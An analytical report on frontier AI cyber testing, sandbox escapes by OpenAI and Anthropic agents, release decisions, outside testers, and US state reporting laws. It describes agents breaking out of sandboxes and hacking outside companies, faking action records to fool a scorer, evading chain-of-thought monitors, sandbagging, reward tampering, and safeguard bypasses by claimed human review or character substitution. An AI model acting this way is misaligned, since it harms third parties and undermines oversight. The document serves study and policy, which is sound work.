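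The evidence on Astra's own conduct is more mixed. OpenAI built a "honeypot" test, which gives a model an opportunity to attack nearby systems when it cannot easily solve its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. But in AISI's simulated security test, Astra completed unrequested supply-chain attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

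The results may differ partly because OpenAI counted attempts in its honeypot test, while AISI counted completed attacks. The test situations also differed: OpenAI used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and had put particular effort into teaching Astra to respect restrictions. A model may learn to avoid one kind of forbidden shortcut and still take another. Both tests ran without the cyber safeguards that ordinary customers get, so neither shows how often the released model would misbehave. But AISI's result makes it hard to treat the honeypot result as strong evidence that Astra generally stays within its limits.

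A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated the day of the release, has sections on alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers. OpenAI therefore had at least some outside findings when it decided to release the model.

### GPT-6.1 and the November releases

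OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later cited the decision as an example of holding a model back when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards.

The High and Critical thresholds alone cannot explain this decision, because they measure what a model can do. An obedient model and a disobedient one with the same skills would receive the same rating. A model's behavior matters later, when the developer has to show that its safeguards are sufficient. If a model ignores its limits, one of the main arguments for releasing it is weaker, and this matters more the better the model is at hacking. GPT-6.1 Astra presumably failed at the safeguards stage, although it may have been no better at hacking than the model already on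 sale.

OpenAI skipped to GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter version, GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day, rates both models Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports the results of an internal test on recent flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 percent of attempts and Sol in 50.5 percent, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Sol is meant for everyday work and costs developers a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra, yet on this test it was a far better attacker than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had agonised over in August.

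Irregular also tested the new Astra and found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. No model succeeded against a fully protected target, and none solved the 15 hardest challenges, so a Critical rating does not mean that a model can break into every target.

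OpenAI tightened the default limits on risky requests after finding that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well, according to a company explanation quoted by the AI commentator Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The company concedes that the tighter limits hinder some legitimate research and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Refusing more requests outright is probably the quickest fix when a model becomes easier to trick, but it also makes the model less useful to honest users.

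The same system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Zvi argues that such monitoring has lost its value where it matters most, or soon will, but he accepts that monitors that also see the model's actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. This is a serious problem for future release decisions because OpenAI counted chain-of-thought monitoring among the safeguards that made the first Astra safe enough to release. If the trend continues, OpenAI will need to rely more on other protections.

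Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 at around the same time. According to Zvi, GPT-6.2 Astra matched it on one index of general ability and trailed it by three points on another. These indices don't measure hacking, but when the two companies' models are this close, either company would risk losing customers by holding one back for long. The exceptions for competitors in both companies' policies therefore matter in practice.

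### Who gets the hacking functions?

Developers use tiered access, which gives vetted users cyber functions that the public does not get, to try to avoid choosing between releasing a model and withholding it. At launch, the public version of GPT-6 Astra would help with defensive tasks such as checking code for security problems but would not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI gave advanced functions first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. It also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk.

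OpenAI's published cyber scores for Astra came from a version with Daybreak Blue access. The scores therefore reflect the version vetted users get, and overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the default one. On 5 November, OpenAI announced another cybersecurity product, GPT-6 Cyber, which is listed in its *Safety* news.

Anthropic also restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It has since released models in pairs, named Fable and Mythos, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Selling them under two names at least makes it obvious that the safeguards don't remove the model's capability.

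Tiered access works only if the developer vets people well and their accounts stay secure. Under OpenAI's framework, trust in the users can be a reason to consider a release safe, but a trustworthy company can still have its credentials stolen, as ShinyHunters' victims did. A stolen key to a vetted account would be more useful to an attacker than a key to an ordinary account, because it might give access to functions that the public version refuses.

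The opposite risk is that defenders cannot get access when they need it, as happened to Hugging Face's investigators in July. A programme that vets security teams in advance would help companies that had already joined, but most organisations do not expect to be attacked soon. A small firm that applies during a break-in may have to wait while the intruder keeps working.

Restrictions meant to stop hackers can also affect other users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks might stop long-running tasks or work with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but when software calls the model directly, the task stops.

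### Who checks the developer?

OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing when the company decides that a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. OpenAI considers the testers' findings but makes the release decision itself.

AISI has the clearest record of testing these models' cyber abilities before release. It finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range on 13 November, four days before the launch. Four days is enough for a developer to tighten a classifier or limit access, but probably not to retrain a model with a deeper problem. CAISSI, the American centre, depends on voluntary agreements with developers. In August, OpenAI said it would work with relevant government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra, which left the company to choose the testers.

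A biology test shows that outside testers can change a release even on a short schedule. SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With its separate classifiers turned off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI supplied a corrected version, which refused every such request, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw would have mattered only if the classifiers had failed. An outside cyber tester could look for the same weakness by testing each layer of safeguards separately.

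In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match that commitment. By November, OpenAI had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assignment, evaluators from these firms can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible.

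METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This could help explain how training shapes a model's willingness to break rules, a question that the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack could not address. Apollo gets selected models, some unreleased, along with training data and records of flagged behaviour. It will look for signs that a model might secretly work against its developer and check whether existing safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

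Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and study models during training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's research staff, but Goodfire will also publish them. This arrangement may be the best way to fix problems early, but it makes Goodfire partly a collaborator on the models it examines. OpenAI describes all four agreements as a first phase, with longer embedded work to follow, and Zvi calls the evaluators only "somewhat embedded".

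The four assignments focus on a model's behaviour and OpenAI's ability to monitor it, rather than on how well the model can attack computer systems. That focus is reasonable after a summer of control incidents and fits the reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The public still depends for an outside view of whether a model has reached High or Critical in cybersecurity mainly on AISI and on companies such as Irregular that developers invite to test their models.

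## Should developers test models on offensive cyber tasks?

OpenAI's agents would presumably have left Hugging Face alone if nobody had set them hacking exercises, which raises the question of whether such exercises are worth the risk. The usual argument for them has three premises: general benchmarks don't show how well a model can attack, attackers will find the ability if testers don't, and developers and defenders act differently once they know about it. If all three are true, somebody should test a model before attackers get hold of it.

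### Do the premises hold?

Newer and more capable models are usually better at hacking, so general benchmarks are a rough guide to hacking ability, but they can mislead. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, was much better at attacking Chrome than GPT-6 Astra. Even AISI, which follows these models closely, did not expect any model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy.

A developer can also limit a model's hacking skill while its other skills improve. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, says in a post quoted by Zvi that K3.1 Pro's offensive ability is "by design, below what our pipeline can produce". If Moonshot is right, the model's very high scores on general benchmarks would overstate its hacking ability. The only way to check is to run an offensive test.

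The second premise is sound for any model that attackers can use, as the many intrusions carried out with Claude show. It is weaker for a model that stays inside the company. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a criminal would have had to steal it to discover what it could do. Developers may still have good reasons to test such a model, for example if employees will use it. Attackers also need time to turn an ability into a successful attack. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, sees "a huge delta" between understanding a vulnerability and using it in an operation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

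Plenty of evidence shows that test results change what people do. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The following month, 35 members of the House of Representatives asked the White House to prepare for a large number of such discoveries, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan*. The chairman of a House hearing in June said that the most advanced model had gone to roughly 50 large companies for defensive use because it was too dangerous to release publicly (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Infostart's *Lecsapott a veszélyesnek ítélt AI az amerikai kormányzati rendszer gyenge pontjaira* (2026) relays a Reuters story, based on unnamed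 sources, that CISA used Mythos to search government code and found numerous vulnerabilities.

It is unclear whether defenders do enough with the results. More than 99 percent of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched when Anthropic made its announcement. Repairs had only just begun, so that figure doesn't show how they went, but the lawmakers worried that patching might not keep up.

Governments can also react in ways that hurt defenders. After Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with cyber restrictions, the White House demanded that the company cut off foreign users. The model went offline worldwide until around the start of July. Dozens of security leaders warned that the crackdown might weaken American defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said it set a precedent that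 American models "can't do defensive security research". If developers expect a shutdown whenever a model looks good at hacking, they have a reason to test less, or at least to publish less.

### Objections to testing

The most obvious objection is that tests have already harmed people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43 break-ins, though several might hit the same victim, as four of the six did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that cyber evaluations are unusually likely to cause this kind of trouble, because they favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles and testers run them many thousands of times.

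But a test can measure a model's hacking skill without giving it access to outsiders' systems. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, and the loss of realism seems worth accepting. The objection is therefore strong against badly contained tests but much weaker against testing in general.

Testers can turn off the safeguards that stop customers from misusing a model and keep the ones that confine a test to its sandbox. This addresses the complaint that testers remove a capable model's safeguards just when it is trying to attack something. Anthropic has since built a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The model can still attack its assigned target, so the classifier should barely lower its score.

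Published benchmarks might also help attackers train their own models, because a program that automatically scores exploits can provide the reward signal for training. It isn't clear how much this has helped anyone. The software flaws these benchmarks use are often already public, and serious training costs more than most criminals can afford, though a government could pay for it. Publication has, however, helped models under test. In July, OpenAI's agents inferred from the ExploitGym paper how a scorer might catch them and planned how to avoid detection.

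A developer can keep its exercises private and publish only the scores, but then outsiders cannot repeat the test. The House members who wrote to the White House wanted rules for deciding which sensitive findings, such as exploit code, should go to the public, which to trusted defenders and which only to the government. The same approach would suit test exercises.

Test results are also harder to interpret when models cheat or recognise that they are being tested. If a model scores high and its transcripts show no cheating, it almost certainly has the ability. A low score may mean that it can't do the task or that it held back. In an example from outside cybersecurity, Zvi relays a user's report that Claude Opus 5.5 now plays dumb by default when asked to identify an author, although the user could still get it to show the ability. Offensive tests are therefore better at revealing danger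 than at proving safety. This is a reason to distrust reassuring results, but it seems a poor reason not to test.

As a partial remedy, OpenAI's September guidelines tell developers to track how often models recognise tests and to stop further work when the rate reaches a level they have set, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also say automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought. If a grader could punish suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to stop writing it down.

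Critics also object that developers grade their own models. This is a good reason to bring in outside testers, who have found weaknesses the developers missed. Government testers found they could get past some of Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*.

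The last objection is that a bad score may not matter. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after rating it Critical. The test results still led to measures such as the August pauses and the limits on hacking functions, but OpenAI chose these itself.

In a proposal reported on 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set level of capability. They left open how to enforce this. They would base the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words in a text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is a very general measure, so unless the other evaluations included offensive tests, a model could become a much better hacker without reaching the next level. Perplexity values are also hard to compare between companies,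 as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges.

### Training models to attack

Testing measures the abilities a model already has, but training it on offensive tasks may give it new ones, because the developer rewards successful attacks and the model keeps what it learns. The argument that attackers will find the ability anyway is therefore much weaker for training than for testing. Developers have to justify training by what defenders gain, such as a model that can prove a suspected flaw is real by exploiting it.

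A faulty exercise also does more lasting damage in training than in a test. It may produce one bad test run, but in training it can reward the model for breaking the rules, and every later user may then get a model that has learned to do so.

Anthropic tested the danger by training a model of its Opus class on 80 real exercises that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found could be cheated. It then put the model in simulated situations, some based on the Hugging Face attack, in which another language model supplied the results of its actions. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far.

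This is good evidence that rewarding cheating makes a model more willing to do harm. It doesn't show that well-made hacking exercises do, because Anthropic chose the 80 exercises for being easy to cheat on, whatever their subject. Still, developers find it hard to keep faulty exercises out of training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of cheating. In April, it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems with more than 10 percent of them. Its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

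Developers should therefore need a better reason to train a model on attacks than to test it on them. They can also limit what they train, as Moonshot did when it held back K3.1 Pro. However, Moonshot intends to make its open-weight models better at hacking over time, and nobody can monitor how people use those models after downloading them.

### What stopped after July, and what changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and had resumed external ones by 31 August, Reuters reported. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that both leading companies had now paused some work over safety.

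| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Briefly, from 23 July |
| Anthropic | Outside partners' cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Several weeks, from 23 July |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning exercises | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| Anthropic | Initial training of new frontier models | Six weeks' delay |
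| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | From just after the July attack, then restarted case by case |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, after an incident on 20 September |

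Anthropic says its six-week delay was unrelated to any security incident. Almost all of these dates and durations come from the companies, so outsiders have to take them largely on trust.

Pauses delay safety research as well as commercial work, because researchers need to run models to study their behaviour. In August, OpenAI still had many Astra projects on hold and was moving safety and alignment work to its new, more secure systems first.

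Before it resumed external tests, Anthropic asked every organisation testing unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of rules. By default, the sandbox must have no internet access, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that each exercise has a solution. A person or an automated system must monitor each run live and stop it if the model leaves its assigned scope. Previously, Anthropic mostly ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts after the runs.

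Testers should tell the model "you should not access the internet" rather than "you do not have internet access", because the first wording stays clear even if the sandbox fails. A model that has been told it has no access and then finds some may conclude that the internet it has found is part of the simulation, which is roughly what seems to have happened in Anthropic's cases.

According to OpenAI's November account of its safeguards, the company built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control would have been useful in July, although somebody would still have had to recognise the attack and give the order.

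### Safety cases

In September, OpenAI proposed a more formal check, which would require structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested them as one way for developers to explain why a model is safe enough to build or release.

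The main claim in a safety case for an offensive test might be that the model will not reach outside systems. The developer would support this with evidence that the sandbox holds and that the monitor catches any escapes. Suppose the sandbox fails in one run in 1,000, and the monitor misses one escape in 100. If these failures are independent, a model gets out unnoticed in one run in 100,000, and 10,000 runs carry about a 10 percent chance of at least one such escape. But the failures may well be correlated, because a model clever enough to defeat the sandbox may also be good at deceiving the monitor. A useful safety case would have to account for that possibility.

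Under OpenAI's guidelines, someone other than the safety case's author writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, each of them can veto the run alone. Training stops automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time. Auditors get enough access to check the evidence, and a newly discovered problem that undermines the argument triggers a plan to pause the affected runs.

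An individual veto is a much stronger check than the advisory committee in OpenAI's 2025 framework, whose recommendations OpenAI's leaders can reject. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and has some interest in the run going ahead. The guidelines also focus on reinforcement learning and do not cover internal or public use of a finished model. It is less clear how far they would apply to a separate evaluation like the one in July. By November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that they were slowing its releases.

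### Would ordinary security have been enough?

In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Satya Thallam (2026) argues that the summer's failures happened because companies ran faulty test environments, not because the models outsmarted them. He says years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures. He does not claim to know whether Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic said, and thinks the answer doesn't change what should be done. He suggests that Congress could require companies to report such incidents.

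He is clearly right about Anthropic's three break-ins. The internet connection was open by mistake, and Anthropic says its models did not need to hack their way out. It also admits it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, although security specialists have long recommended several.

OpenAI's case is harder because its agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, so installing every available update would not have stopped them. OpenAI concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The incident on 20 September also gives Thallam's critics some support. After OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its defences, a model in training still found a weakness in the network's configuration and got limited internet access.

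Yet a configuration error is an ordinary mistake. Old security principles can also limit the damage from an unknown flaw, because a compromised server with no route to the internet cannot give a model internet access. After July, OpenAI applied this idea by redesigning its network so that a single compromised service should not be enough to let a model out. Staff had also seen the warning signs in June and let the test continue.

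Ordinary security would probably have prevented all of the summer's break-ins if the companies had applied it thoroughly. It will be harder to rely on as models get better at finding overlooked gaps. OpenAI now has its strongest models attack its own containment continuously, which is sensible, but a model could still escape through a single gap that this testing missed. Thallam's argument also doesn't explain why the models behaved as they did, which matters because customers will run similar agents outside a sandbox.

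### Who should run the tests?

Developers could test alone, as they mostly did a few years ago. They know their models best and can test them every few days during training, long before an outsider could arrange access. They can also fix what they find. But they have a commercial interest in a reassuring result, and the July attack shows that even a rich and technically skilled company can fail to contain a test properly.

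Licensed outsiders would be more independent. In October, Senators Cantwell and Rounds called for mandatory federal standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). But independence doesn't make a tester careful. Anthropic's break-ins happened in environments built by Irregular, which also worked for Anthropic's competitors. A licence could make rules like Anthropic's compulsory for every tester and let a regulator suspend any tester that broke them. Licensing would help less if developers still chose and paid their testers, because a firm that wants repeat business may hesitate to report problems.

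Governments could instead run the most dangerous tests in secure facilities. They have no product to sell, and they know about real attacks they cannot discuss with companies. The US government signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme for early government access. NSA analysts had reportedly been testing Mythos in a closed environment since April. Anthropic says that American and British government testers have materially improved the security of its systems.

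Government testers make mistakes too. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test and the model took unauthorised actions online, though AISI found no real-world harm. Classified results are also hard for anyone outside government to check, and an intelligence agency may want to use a model's new attack as well as warn people about it. In the United States, distrust between developers and the government is another problem. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and a developer treated this way may hesitate to give the government an unreleased model to test.

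It would probably be best to divide the testing among developers, governments and licensed testers. Developers would keep doing routine tests during training, in sealed environments that outsiders inspect. Full attacks by the strongest models, with their safeguards off, would take place in government facilities with no internet connection. Licensed testers would repeat a sample of the developers' tests and publish their conclusions without the exploit code. This would be slower and more expensive than the present arrangement, and a government with few skilled staff might hold up releases for months. The new system could start with the models that developers rate as most dangerous, which for OpenAI would now mean Astra and its successors.

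## Who must report an AI-run intrusion under American law now in force?

American law puts most reporting duties on the victim of an intrusion, so a developer whose agent attacks another company usually has no duty to tell anyone. As of early December 2026, California's frontier AI law is in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to report certain incidents, but they define those incidents narrowly. California officials decided that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet their state's definition.

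### What victims have to report

No federal law deals specifically with dangerous behaviour by AI models, as CNA explained in September 2026, so a company attacked by an agent must follow the rules for ordinary breaches. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The disclosure must cover the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company. Because the deadline runs from the company's decision, investors may learn of a break-in some time after it happened.

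All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain types of personal information, and some also require them to notify a regulator. Federal rules add duties for some industries, such as healthcare and finance.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) directs CISA to write a rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, to report serious incidents. Operators' duties under CIRCIA depend on whether that rule is in effect, which they can check with CISA.

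These duties depend on what happened to the victim's business or data. If an agent copies a hospital's patient records, the hospital must notify patients just as it would if a person had stolen them. If the agent copies only source code, state breach laws probably don't apply, however sophisticated the attack was.

Hugging Face may therefore have had few legal duties of its own. It found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with hacking benchmarks, and it found no access to other customer content. The agents also took staff and service credentials, which may count as personal information in some states but not others. Most of the reported attacks by runaway agents exposed no personal data, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis.

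OpenAI was also partly a victim, because the agents took over one of its servers. But a compromised test server would not trigger the breach laws unless it exposed personal information, and the SEC rule would apply only to a public company that considered the incident material. The same conditions apply to most alarming behaviour a developer discovers in testing.

The developer can therefore often decide when to disclose an intrusion. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during tests by an outside laboratory. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

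### Which developers do the state laws cover?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

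A model can count as a frontier model before anyone outside the company uses it, so OpenAI's unreleased research model was not exempt merely because OpenAI never meant to sell it. A testing company such as Irregular has no reporting duty under these laws unless it trains a frontier model itself, even if it built the environment from which a model escaped.

New York and Illinois use almost identical definitions. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), passed in July 2026, uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

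The duty to report qualifying incidents covers frontier developers of any size, including smaller companies that have trained a sufficiently powerful model. All three laws set fines for failing to report, but these apply only to large developers.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define it in the same four ways:

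- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

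A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

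The damage must come from a single incident. If an agent hacked 100 companies and caused $20 million of damage at each, the total would be $2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 100 separate incidents. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

Most misuse would also fall outside the definition. The fourth category requires a model to deceive its developer, but in the GTG-1002 campaign, the attackers deceived Claude into attacking companies. The other categories require deaths, injuries or harm on a catastrophic scale. Anthropic could therefore find a similar campaign and not have to report it under these laws.

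SB 53's narrowness was partly a political compromise. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which legislators weakened before it passed. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), they limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the $100 million revenue threshold for a large developer, and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

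### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | In force since 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it did | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
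| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

In all three states, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

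The final version of New York's RAISE Act became law on 27 March 2026, and the new office can write rules to implement it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets the deadlines. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same 72-hour deadline in Illinois. Fischer and Presta report that the Illinois law takes effect at the beginning of 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's bill text sets the 2028 dates for the framework and audit duties, and the final text sets the penalties.

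Anthropic announced its models' three break-ins six days after finding them. If the break-ins had been reportable, a report made that day would have been well within California's deadline but about three days past New York's and Illinois's. Those two states' laws also make reporting harder to delay, because a developer cannot wait for certainty once it has reason to believe that a qualifying incident occurred.

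The reports can be short. The states' reporting forms must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, doesn't require the developer to explain how the incident happened, give the state its transcripts, or notify the victim. Even if the attack had been reportable, OpenAI could have reported it without warning Hugging Face.

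The public may also learn little. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests in all three states, although officials can pass them to other parts of government. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but it also means outsiders cannot tell from a lack of published reports whether developers are complying.

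Members of the public can also file reports, so a victim such as Hugging Face could alert California directly. The state's office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Large developers must also send the state, about every three months, a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* also sets out this duty. The summaries could alert officials to risky models before an incident and give them some idea of what unreleased models can do. But the duty covers only assessments a developer has made, so one that assesses less may have less to send.

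### Did the Hugging Face breach qualify?

The attack caused no deaths or physical injuries, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked the breach against each part of that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that the law arguably did not apply. Wijk and colleagues later published findings from the agents' transcripts that change some of this analysis.

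The model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible but uncertain. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, but they might simply have used every method available, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

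The transcripts later showed that some agents had faked the record of some of their actions. OpenAI could still argue that they were trying to fool an automated scorer that did not exist, rather than the company. That defence is fairly weak, because the agents believed OpenAI was using such a scorer to check their work. Trying to deceive a developer's monitoring system seems close to what the law describes, even if the agents were mistaken about how the system worked.

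OpenAI would have a better argument that the deception did not subvert its controls. The agents escaped by exploiting software flaws, which subverted the controls but was not obviously deceptive. The faked records were deceptive, but they were small experiments and may have had little to do with the escape. However, the law seems to require only that the deception be aimed at subverting controls or monitoring. It does not clearly require the attempt to succeed, so the faked records might meet this requirement on their own.

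The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better. The exclusion covers evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI designed its test to measure whether agents could exploit specified flaws. If it had designed the test to see whether agents would falsify their records, the exclusion would apply to the falsified records.

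KQED also describes the law as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm. That description omits the fourth category, which does not require actual harm.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered an attack with no injuries and limited financial harm too remote from a disaster that kills dozens of people or costs $1 billion. They also pointed out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, so the requirement would exclude very little if every such improvement counted.

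There is a reasonable case for the opposite view, because the definition of catastrophic risk explicitly includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control, and the agents did both. Hundreds of them attacked together even though OpenAI had meant them to work separately, which is some evidence that similar agents could do far more damage to a more vulnerable target. But the law also requires the manner of the deception to demonstrate the increased risk, and a few falsified records are much weaker evidence of that risk than the attack as a whole.

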